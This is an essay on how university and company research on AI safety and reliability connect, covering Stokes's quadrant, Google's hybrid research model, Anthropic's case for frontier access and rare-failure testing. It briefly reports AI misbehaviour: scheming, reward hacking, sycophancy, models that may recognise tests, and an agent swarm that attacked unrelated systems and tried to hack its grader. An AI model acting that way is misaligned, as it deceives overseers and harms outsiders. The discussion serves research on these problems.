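# How Academic and Industrial AI Research Work Together on Safe and Reliable Systems

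## How university and company AI research are connected

Universities, the companies that build AI systems, and a smaller number of nonprofit and government bodies all do research on making those systems safe and reliable. They read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. University researchers are normally free to publish what they find, while researchers at an AI company can study its systems from the inside, but the company decides what they publish.

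Safety research means finding, explaining or preventing harmful behaviour in AI systems, such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers never intended. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo, which tests models for scheming, worked with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stress-test training methods that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming. The two organisations also found that, as training by reward continues, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what the user asked for.

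Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under the conditions in which people use it. A model often performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) lists this problem alongside hallucination, the confident invention of false information. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) fail in roughly one attempt in three, though newer agents may do better. Safety and reliability overlap considerably in practice, because the sort of failure that harms nobody when an agent is booking a train could kill someone in a drug prescription.

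Universities write most AI papers. The most relevant companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few others that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Outside evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, and Transluce, a research group. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week check on how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). Governments also have testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Government institutions of all kinds produced 12.4% of AI publications in 2024, according to the research chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, though very little of that can have come from institutes that test frontier models.

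### How knowledge passes between them

Published papers are the most visible connection between university and company AI research. In 2017, researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, published the Transformer, a neural-network design. Anybody could read the paper, and the design became a crucial part of a competitor's product, ChatGPT. Other papers have both university and company authors. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* gives the example of a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then a Microsoft employee, which showed that commercial facial-recognition systems had gender and racial bias.

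Much AI know-how is never published because people learn it by running many experiments. They take it with them when they change jobs, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Money tends to go the other way, from companies to universities. For example, the MIT project FutureTech, which produced those hiring figures and other parts of the best-known measurements of company influence over AI research, receives grants from Accenture, Microsoft and IBM as well as the National Science Foundation.

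Many university researchers also build their models with PyTorch and TensorFlow, libraries that began at Meta and Google, as Eastwood notes in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Companies also release some models as open-weight, so anyone can download, study and change the trained parameters. They are much less willing to share the training code. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only 4 with open-source code.

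The newest channel is access to private systems. In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began giving a team from METR nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. An early result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. OpenAI followed in November with a pilot for four outside organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces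 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive.

People and papers can move in either direction between universities and companies. Companies decide whether to provide grants, software and access to their systems, and can later stop providing them.

### Three ideas about research and its uses

Arguments about where safety research should be done are mostly older arguments about science and technology in general. The oldest dates to *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led American wartime research. The report popularized what people now call the linear model, in which basic science makes discoveries, applied research turns them into inventions, and development turns the inventions into products.

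The political scientist Donald Stokes criticized this model in the 1990s. His *Completing the Bush Model* attributes to Bush two main claims about basic research, that scientists do it without thought of practical ends and that it sets the pace of technological improvement. Bush also warned that applied work drives out pure work when the two are mixed. Scientists had a political reason to favor this theory. They wanted the government's wartime funding to continue and its wartime control to end, and they could argue for both if useful technology flows from undirected research. University researchers who take company money today want much the same arrangement, with funding but without company control.

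If Vannevar Bush was right, safety research belongs at some distance from product teams, whose deadlines would otherwise crowd out slower questions. The distance would do little harm, because good findings would still reach engineers eventually. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's rise, fits this view. It came out of graduate work at Stanford, and the university patented it, as Chesterman and Loy recount. But practice sometimes comes before theory. *RIP: The Basic/Applied Research Dichotomy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of thermodynamics, which owes a great deal to the steam engine that preceded it.

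In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes (1997) challenged the split between basic and applied science. He proposed replacing the line between them with a plane that classifies research by two separate questions, whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researchers have a use in mind.

| | No use in mind | Use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
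| **Does not seek it** | Stokes left this one unnamed | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr studied the structure of the atom with no product in view. Edison wanted commercial lighting and, according to Stokes, would not give his staff five minutes to think about what their discoveries meant. Pasteur is hard to place on a line from basic to applied research because he belongs at both ends. He developed a new branch of science while working on anthrax in sheep, spoilage in wine and milk, and rabies in people.

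The example closest to AI is Irving Langmuir, who studied the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric. No scientist had seen surfaces like these until the technology produced them. Langmuir's work on their physics won him a Nobel Prize and laid the basis for patents that protected the company's market for years. Much AI safety research is similar. Nobody could study how a language model behaves towards its grader until companies had trained such models, and the newest ones are inside those companies. When researchers study a product, separating them from engineering can cut off their access to it.

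Stokes did not simply recommend that everybody merge, although readers differ on this. The article in Issues in Science and Technology has him arguing that research is best done in Pasteur's quadrant, while *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* says he neither ranked that quadrant above Bohr's or Edison's nor wanted government funding to favour it. His own essay falls between these readings. He wanted policy to put more weight on use-inspired work, but he also described science and technology as "two loosely coupled trajectories" that often advance without each other. One of his stories also supports Bush's view. Edison once noticed an odd effect in a heated filament, wrote it down and moved on. Stokes suggests that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to ask what the effect meant.

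Bush and Stokes were mainly concerned with where knowledge comes from, while Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal asked what a company needs in order to use knowledge from elsewhere. Their 1990 paper, *Absorptive Capacity*, defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. Their central claim is that this ability depends on what the firm already knows. They cite students who learned the programming language Lisp much more effectively if they had learned Pascal first, and earlier research showing that firms with their own research and development make better use of outside findings. A company's research therefore produces its own results and also helps the company follow other people's work. This ability builds up over time, so a firm that neglects a field early may find it hard to enter later.

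By this reasoning, safety work would suffer if universities did all the research and companies only built the systems, because nobody at the companies would be able to use the papers. Hiring one well-read scientist, whom Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, would not solve the problem. They argue that the colleagues to whom the gatekeeper explains the findings need background knowledge too. When a technology is changing fast and it is unclear who in the firm will need which result, they think it better to expose a broad range of staff to outside work.

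But Cohen and Levinthal's theory also implies a risk for companies that bring everything inside. People who share a specialised language communicate efficiently with each other but can lose touch with everyone else. In the extreme case, known as "not invented here" syndrome, a group stops taking in outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that this may explain an earlier finding that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer they have been together. The theory therefore equally supports having safety researchers inside companies and a good supply of people outside who think differently.

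### How the balance moved

For a long time, AI research roughly followed Bush's division, with universities concentrating on basic research and training, and companies on commercial applications. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes this tradition as already shifting. The best-known measurements of the shift are in a 2023 *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. At ten leading conferences, the share of papers with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Across 20 standard benchmarks, companies, alone or with university partners, had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022.

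MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* attributes this growth to company dominance in computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. The Brookings account goes further, drawing on Stokes to argue that basic and applied AI research overlap so closely that universities and companies are unlikely to specialize in one each. Thompson contrasts this with pharmaceuticals, where academics can identify drug targets at reasonable cost and companies can pay for the clinical trials. He told Eastwood that work on a system like ChatGPT can't be divided that way, because new functions have to be added on top of the whole existing model. His argument is persuasive for building frontier models but less obviously true of studying them, since a researcher can test a model for bias or deception without being able to build one.

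Companies came to dominate model building much more than publishing. Färber and Tampakis found that academia still produced the vast majority of AI publications in the decade they examined, but papers with a company author drew significantly more citations and more attention online. Färber and Tampakis also cite an analysis of three leading conferences in which purely academic papers took up fashionable topics about two years later than company papers did.

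Stanford HAI attributes 87 of 95 notable models from 2025, or 91.6%, to industry, one to academia and five to collaborations between the two. Industry's share is lower than the earlier study's 96%, but this doesn't show a decline, because that study counted the largest models, while HAI's AI Index uses a hand-picked list based partly on historical significance and citations. Academia, by contrast, produced 68.1% of publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%, though industry's share was about a quarter in the United States.

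Companies are writing fewer of the most-cited AI papers by themselves. The AI Index counted 17 industry papers among the year's 100 most-cited in 2021 and 6 in 2024. The 2024 count must leave out some papers that companies wrote with outside partners, because Google alone had seven papers on that year's list. Companies may be withholding more of their research, or they may be publishing more of their best work jointly. Citation counts are not enough to determine which.

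The share of AI papers written jointly by universities and companies has not grown overall. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected AI preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to sort them by the authors' employers. The yearly total rose from 12,520 to 44,832, but in most months between 15% and 25% of the papers had both academic and industry affiliations.

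They compared the share of mixed papers with the share expected if authors had teamed up at random. The calculation used actual team sizes, because bigger teams are more likely to include both kinds of author by chance. Suppose 70% of authors were academics and 30% worked for companies. A five-author paper would then be all-academic with probability 0.7⁵, about 17%, and all-company with probability 0.3⁵, well under 1%, which leaves about 83% mixed. Their collaboration index is the observed share of mixed papers divided by the expected share, so a value of 1 would mean that employers made no difference to who writes with whom. The monthly values mostly fell between 0.23 and 0.37, with no sustained rise apart from a modest one in research on human-computer interaction.

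The sorting method could not identify the affiliations on about 37% of the 2025 papers. To correct for such gaps, Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 unidentified papers by hand for each year and reassigned the rest in proportion, which raised the index to roughly 0.33 to 0.47. With that correction, mixed papers made up about 27% of the total in 2021 and 28% in 2025. An index below 1 is not very surprising, since people usually write with colleagues at their own institution. More interestingly, university and company researchers kept writing together at about the same rate throughout the boom that followed ChatGPT.

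These counts cover all AI research. Safety research is a small part of it and could follow a different pattern.

People who accept these figures still disagree about where safety research should be done, and much of the disagreement is about facts. They disagree about whether researchers' work changes when they leave a university for a company, and whether the rest of the field loses it. They also disagree about whether findings reach products. Bush assumed that they would, but Cohen and Levinthal gave reasons to doubt it unless somebody at the company can use them. Some worry that a firm with the power to decide what gets published will also end up deciding which questions researchers ask. Others dispute how much outsiders can learn from open-weight models, public products and whatever access companies choose to grant. The case for doing safety research inside companies depends heavily on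 whether a company that does more of it ends up with safer systems, which is hard to check.

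## The case for joining safety research to product engineering

Researchers and engineers who share a team don't have to hand findings over to each other. A separate research lab has to persuade engineers to read its paper, rebuild its prototype and make the result work for millions of people, and a good idea can fail at any of those stages. Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity gives one reason to expect such failures. Google organised its research to avoid this problem years before AI companies made a similar argument about safety.

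### Google's hybrid research model

Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012), in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*, described how Google, their employer, had the same teams do computer science research and build products. They called this a hybrid research model. Its aim was to bring users large practical benefits within a few years at most. Teams therefore wrote production code, or something close to it, from the first day, and rarely built elaborate prototypes, which would delay the improved service. The same people then maintained the software and helped to run it. Spector and colleagues thought this model removed most of the risk in passing a technology from research to engineering, a step that had given other companies trouble.

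Spector and colleagues also wanted research to happen on real systems with real users. Google's infrastructure let a few engineers build a new service, release it to users and measure the results. Teams could test an idea at scale instead of debating it, and even a failed attempt produced useful data for the next one. In Stokes's scheme, they placed Google's research with Pasteur's and Edison's rather than Bohr's.

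Long projects were the obvious difficulty, so Google split them into shorter steps with measurable results, each of which might have commercial value even if the whole project never succeeded. Google Research's *Our Unique Approach to Research* (2012), a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives Google Translate as an example. The team expanded it to 64 languages over several years, let users correct bad translations, and began to take account of sentence structure. Google would also change course on a long project that wasn't working, as it did with Google Health.

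Spector and colleagues described five ways in which research and engineering came together at Google:

1. A product team solves a problem that is new because of Google's size, and the solution turns out to be a research result. This was the most common pattern. It produced MapReduce, a system for spreading a huge computation across many machines.
2. A research group builds something and then runs it as a product, as happened with Google Translate.
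3. A research group invents a technique and engineers add it to an existing product. YouTube's engineers did this with audio and video fingerprinting, which can recognise a recording from its content.
4. Researchers and engineers tackle a problem together. Google's Market Algorithms group worked with the advertising teams on the algorithms that select ads.
5. An engineering team starts a project and the research group takes it over, because it needs more time or matters to more than one team. YouTube's recommendations began in several engineering groups, and researchers later continued the work with different, perhaps deeper, algorithms.

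Spector and colleagues say the fingerprinting example follows the traditional model, in which researchers hand their work over to a product team. They suggest the handover went well because the researchers had already shown that the technique worked on real data at production scale. Work on YouTube recommendations moved the other way, from the product teams to a research group. So even Google kept a research group for work that needed more room, although that group also ran large production systems.

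It is unclear how well this worked. Google published 13 papers in 2003 and 279 in 2011, but the company was growing very fast in those years, so the rise doesn't show that each researcher was publishing more. Spector and colleagues wrote an insider's account of a successful company and didn't compare Google with firms that organised research differently, so Google might have succeeded with a separate laboratory too.

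Welsh (2012), a Google engineer who had given up a tenured post at Harvard, broadly agreed with their account. He thought the approach got results into products quickly but led to fewer multi-year projects with no early product in sight. When an anonymous commenter objected that other internet companies did the same thing and called it engineering, Welsh replied that Google called it engineering too. He also pointed out that MapReduce, which didn't begin as a research project, had led to much academic work on parallel data processing. But he didn't recommend the approach to universities, because they lack Google's data and don't build products.

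None of these people were writing about AI safety, and the closest the paper comes is mentioning Chrome's security features as an example of a long engineering project that included research. But the reasoning applies fairly easily to safety work. If a researcher discovers that a model gives worse medical advice when the user sounds confident, somebody has to change the model's training, check that the change hasn't broken anything else, and release the new version. A researcher who already works on the training code can start right away, whereas an outsider has to publish and hope that the company takes an interest.

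### Why AI companies want safety researchers near frontier models

AI companies also argue that some of the things safety researchers want to study exist only in the most capable models, an argument Google didn't need in 2012. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this as a major reason the company exists. It argues that Anthropic's most serious concerns might arise only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers can't make much progress on them without such systems. It also argues that some safety methods only work on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

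Anthropic gave two further reasons. Researchers need to know how a safety method changes as models grow, because a fix that works today may not work on the next model. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to produce convincing evidence of the danger, which Anthropic expected would require using large models.

Anthropic argued that the access companies sell to their models is too limited for much safety research. A paying customer can send a model questions and read its answers, but interpretability research, which studies what a model computes internally, requires the trained parameters. Anthropic said the same of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of training a model further, and concluded that it had to develop AI systems itself. Some companies sell limited forms of fine-tuning. Open-weight models allow all of this work but are usually some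 months behind the frontier.

Anthropic made nearly the same point as Google, saying that a company needs to do safety research and also have the institutional knowledge to put new findings into real systems quickly. Its best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. People have argued over whether RLHF counts as safety research, since it also makes models more commercially valuable. Anthropic thinks it does, and says its work on Constitutional AI would have been impossible without it. Product teams readily adopt a safety method that also improves the product, because they would want it anyway.

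Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the evidence for studying frontier models has become much stronger. He compares work on the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anybody to a significant degree. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. One of his examples is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task, and tried to hack the grader evaluating it. Research on a 2023 chatbot couldn't have revealed this behavior, because the chatbot wasn't capable of it.

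The bacteria comparison is probably too harsh on some of Anthropic's own early work. In 2023 the company was already studying deception by training it into small models that were too weak to be dangerous. Researchers can learn something about a failure this way before it appears on its own. But they have to guess which failure to create, and it is hard to see how anyone would have guessed the details of the Hugging Face incident.

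The frontier argument also has a drawback, because someone has to build a dangerous system in order to study it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the present stage, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the same tension in terms of influence. A leading company can do more to pull its competitors towards good practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. That will not do much to reassure people who think the race itself is the main danger, since every company in a race can say that it needs to stay near the front.

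The argument also supports a narrower claim, that safety researchers need to be near the people and computers that train models but don't need to share a team with product engineers. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public, so its researchers had a frontier model and no product to ship. A company could give researchers that proximity and still keep them away from the deadlines of the team that runs the app. Amodei has also proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's, which suggests he doesn't think researchers have to be employees either.

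### How many conversations it takes to find a rare failure

Companies also have far more conversations to study than anyone else, which matters a lot for rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs this chance to be 5% or less, so *np* must be at least ln 20, or almost exactly 3. The tester therefore needs about 3/*p* conversations with no failures, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

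To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million conversations, a tester needs about 3 million conversations without a single failure. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day reaches that number in about 43 minutes. A model could pass the test with a true failure rate just under the limit and still fail nearly 100 times a day on that service. To rule out a rate of more than one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million conversations without a failure, which is three days of the service's traffic.

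These numbers hold only if the tester recognises every failure. If the tester misses half of them, the test needs 6 million conversations instead of 3 million. The test conversations must also resemble real ones. A model may show no failures in 3 million polite conversations about homework and still help the one user in a million who has found a way to get instructions for making a nerve agent.

Better methods can reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) share the worry that a model may seem safe in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. Their method estimates the probability that each query will produce the bad behaviour, because a question that produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts will look harmless to almost anyone who asks it once. They found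 that the largest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries, on behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. At that limit, a test with 100,000 queries could forecast the results of 100 million.

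The rule of three shows that small tests can't rule out rare failures and that a popular service will run into them constantly, but not that the company has to analyse the data itself. A university group could afford 3 million automated conversations, which would cost $30,000 at one cent each. It would have much more trouble getting 3 million real ones, which include the odd and hostile things people type. The company holds those conversations and has good reasons, including its users' privacy, not to share them freely. But it could let outside researchers search them under supervision, or run an outsider's test on them and report the number of failures. Employees have a clearer advantage after somebody finds a failure, because they can change the model.

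### Whether safety can improve in small steps

Spector and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in Google's approach. Teams that work so closely with users can become absorbed in daily business and miss new developments. The model probably also favours incremental research. They described Google's method as mainly hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping the ones that improve the results. This can lead to a result that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists, and they admitted that it might fail if progress required large leaps in very different directions. To compensate, Google brought in visiting academics and interns, gave awards to university researchers and backed a few radical projects, such as self-driving cars.

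They accepted these risks because they believed that computer science advances mostly through many small steps. This is much less clearly true of AI safety. Improving a system in small steps requires a measurement that rises when the system gets better, and Google's measurements came largely from users. User feedback works for translation, where people notice a ridiculous sentence and can correct it, but it works badly for deception, because a user who believes a lie has no reason to complain. Flattery may be even worse, because people often enjoy it. Anthropic warned in 2023 that people might accidentally reward a model for misleading advice. A product team that relied on user ratings could therefore make its model less honest with every update while its scores improved.

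Researchers can avoid some of this by writing tests that don't depend on what users like. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and gave them ten failures to fix, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, checked its scores on public safety benchmarks and tried again. The best methods greatly reduced the failures while mostly preserving the model's general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers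 had up to eight hours each to work on the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse.

Companies can also set themselves measurable safety goals. In February 2026 Anthropic decided to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal in October, about three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards.

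Hill-climbing suits part of safety research. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures because benchmarks for them already existed, and they contrast these with problems that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing a model whose work people can't reliably check, or getting a model to reveal what it knows when it has some reason not to. On problems like these, a flawed human judgment can let a mistake through without a visible drop in the score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's summary of the same work, describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging", even though several common failures are now measurable.

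Good test scores can also mislead. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the worst situation, in which alignment is practically impossible, might look just like the best one until very powerful systems exist. A model that behaves well on every test could be safe, or it could be good at recognising tests. Anthropic hoped that researchers would eventually be able to use interpretability to tell the difference. That work will take a long time and may not succeed, and users of the product would not notice if the company stopped funding it.

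Chen and colleagues' experiment also complicates the argument for proximity. The work that is easiest to do in small steps needed only public benchmarks and half-hour runs on one processor, which many universities could manage. The experiment relied on a strong commercial model as the researcher, but customers can rent such models. Harder problems may well require access to a frontier model's internals, and they fit poorly with a product team's schedule. The strongest reason to keep measurable safety work beside engineering is therefore the one Google gave in 2012, that the people who find a fix can also ship it.

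Anthropic's page for its *Alignment* team currently describes a single group that develops methods and data for training Claude and also tests whether its models stay honest and harmless. A tester who can talk to the trainers will learn quickly why a model misbehaves, but will also have colleagues who want the tests to show that the training worked. The team's structure alone doesn't show how much this affects decisions to release a model, which depend on the whole company.

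### How Google's organisation changed after 2012

For years Google didn't follow its own hybrid model everywhere. DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Fortune (2023) reported that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in the company's products. DeepMind was fairly detached, while Google Brain, which belonged to Google Research, was more integrated. Both did outstanding work, and AlphaFold later won Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, a share of a Nobel Prize. But integration didn't guarantee that Google would get the most out of its own inventions, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on Brain's Transformer.

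ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 alarmed Google, which merged the two laboratories into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, told staff that the merger would significantly accelerate progress and help them build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, promised that the new unit would move faster and work closely with Google's product divisions. He also announced a scientific board to oversee its research, and a vice president of product. Google Research stayed separate and kept subjects such as algorithms, quantum computing, privacy and, at first, responsible AI.

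A year later, in April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google would put all its model building into Google DeepMind. Google Research's Responsible AI teams would move there too, to be closer to where Google builds its models. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to a central Trust and Safety group, which was doing more testing. Like supporters of joint teams, Google cited a stronger feedback loop between models, products and users. In October, Pichai (2024) announced in *The AI opportunity* that the team behind the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT, would also join Google DeepMind, to speed up the release of new models and their post-training. Google DeepMind, formed by merging two research laboratories, was running a consumer product within 18 months of the merger.

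In August 2026 Google brought research and product development closer together again. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research and the app, and report directly to Pichai, Google's chief executive. Hassabis gave up daily management to become the unit's chair. The app had more than 950 million monthly users by then, so Google DeepMind had the large user base that Spector and colleagues valued. It was also under heavy pressure to move faster. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been urging important AI staff to commit fully to Gemini, and had told hundreds of employees in April that the laboratory needed to speed up.

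The months before this reorganisation closely resembled what Spector and colleagues had warned about. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports interviews with three Google DeepMind engineers who blamed delays to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model on the company's failure to prioritise coding. One said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while competitors moved ahead on coding and agents. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in those areas. The engineers also thought their laboratory was losing independence. Google disputed this, saying it would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

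A few anonymous engineers can't settle why a model was late. Anthropic and OpenAI also join research to products, and they got ahead on coding, so the engineers' explanation can't be a simple case against doing so. A more likely lesson is that integrated teams pay most attention to the products they already have. Google had search and a chatbot to defend, while Anthropic and OpenAI had successful tools for programmers. Safety teams inside a company could easily follow a similar pattern, working hardest on the harms that current customers complain about and getting to the others late.

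In the same reorganisation, Google lost two of the people most closely associated with the hybrid model. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, who created MapReduce, left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is investing in it and supplying computing power. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company allows decisions that aren't purely in the firm's financial interest.

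## The case for keeping academic research separate

Many academics share Jeff Dean's worry about financial interests but conclude that universities should keep their research separate from companies. "Separate" can mean several things, and hardly anyone who uses the word wants all of them.

### Five meanings of "separate"

Five kinds of separation come up in these arguments, and each would rule out something different.

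| Kind of separation | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Different topics | An academic studying a problem that companies are already trying to solve |
| Different organisations | A laboratory that a university and a company run together |
| Different funding | Company grants, fellowships and endowed chairs |
| No shared staff | Dual affiliation, in which one person holds a university post and a company post |
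| Freedom to publish | A company blocking, delaying or editing an academic's findings |

A researcher can be independent of industry in some ways but not others. A professor might accept a grant from Google to study its chatbot and keep the right to publish everything she finds. Her colleague might refuse all company money but sign a confidentiality agreement to see a private model, and then need permission to publish.

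People in the dispute combine arguments for separation with support for some ties to industry. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) reports on academics who objected to companies hiring professors part-time, but every critic the reporter spoke to also wanted companies to give universities more money. Varshney, in a presentation for the International Telecommunication Union, praised university laboratories for work that often falls outside the core interest of large companies, but he also listed dual appointments among the useful kinds of partnership.

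People who want universities and companies to study separate topics mostly fear waste, because a university that copies a company's research will usually do it with less money and fewer computers. Bias is the main worry for those who want separate funding or staff.

### The division of labour

At its February 2020 conference in New York, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a debate on the proposition that academics should focus on problems "not of immediate interest to industry", as *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) records. AAAI had promised "luminaries from both industry and academia". The moderator, Kevin Leyton-Brown, polled people on Twitter before and after. *Watch the panel discussions and invited talks from #AAAI20* (Smith, 2020) called the debate light-hearted and warned that the sample was small, so the proposition matters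 more than the vote. Ahmed and Wahed took the proposition as a sign of growing tension between short-term and long-term research.

One reason to keep academic research separate is that companies may give up on an idea decades before it proves useful. Neural networks are a good example. Sam Work's 2016 dissertation, *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, recounts that computer scientists had largely abandoned them by the end of the 1960s. In the 1980s nearly every major American corporation had an AI group, but those groups used or investigated expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to a stock of facts. A university that took its topics from industry in 1985 would have studied expert systems. Meanwhile, researchers from several disciplines revived neural networks, and today's language models descend from their work.

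But public funders haven't always been patient either. A critical report led to severe cuts in British funding for university AI research, and the American military's research agency also reduced its support. Some companies have been more patient. According to ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, LeCun developed convolutional neural networks at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and they became the standard tool for recognising images. Ahmed and Wahed credit a few large corporate laboratories with the transistor, the laser and the graphical user interface. They add that companies in general have cut back on research over the past three decades, but that AI is an exception. So a long project needs a patient funder, but it can sometimes find one outside a university.

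Another reason for academia and industry to study separate topics is that some important questions have no profitable answer. Simon DeDeo, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Axios that an academic might study how social media changes the way people think, whereas a social media company might ask whether people who post sad things use its site for longer. AI100's *What should the roles of academia and industry be*, part of a 2021 report from a long-running study based at Stanford, warns that closer ties between universities and companies may draw attention away from long-term problems and from problems whose study could hurt business.

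AI100 also gives the best reply, which is that companies want to keep their customers, so they have strong incentives to act on privacy and fairness. But it adds that an incentive to act isn't the same as a desire to get things right. The incentive is also weak when customers never learn of the harm or when someone else suffers it. For example, a bank that buys a loan-screening model will complain if the model is slow, but the applicants the model wrongly rejects aren't the model company's customers and may never know what happened.

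Universities can also develop theory before anyone needs it for a product. Varshney's examples include fundamental limit theorems, which prove what no system of a certain kind can do. The rule of three, the statistical result about how many conversations a tester needs, is a simple limit on testing. Anyone can derive it without access to a model, and it will apply to models that don't exist yet. But it holds only if conversations are independent, and they aren't when one attacker shares a successful trick with thousands of others. Theorists need to know something about real use to choose realistic assumptions.

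### Problems that no deployed system has

AAAI's (2025) report on the state of the field described ethics and safety as central themes at all the major AI conferences. The companies that build frontier models now have their own safety teams, so much of this work is plainly of immediate interest to industry. If academics had followed the AAAI proposition literally, they would have had to leave safety research just as powerful models gave them something to study.

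It is also hard to predict what companies will ignore. *The emerging disconnect between business and academic interests in A.I.* (Kahn, 2019) predicted that industry would keep refining narrow algorithms that need a lot of data, while academics moved on to software that learns more like a person. Companies did keep working on methods that need a lot of data, but the result was general-purpose language models. An academic who planned a career around that forecast could have missed the most important development in the field.

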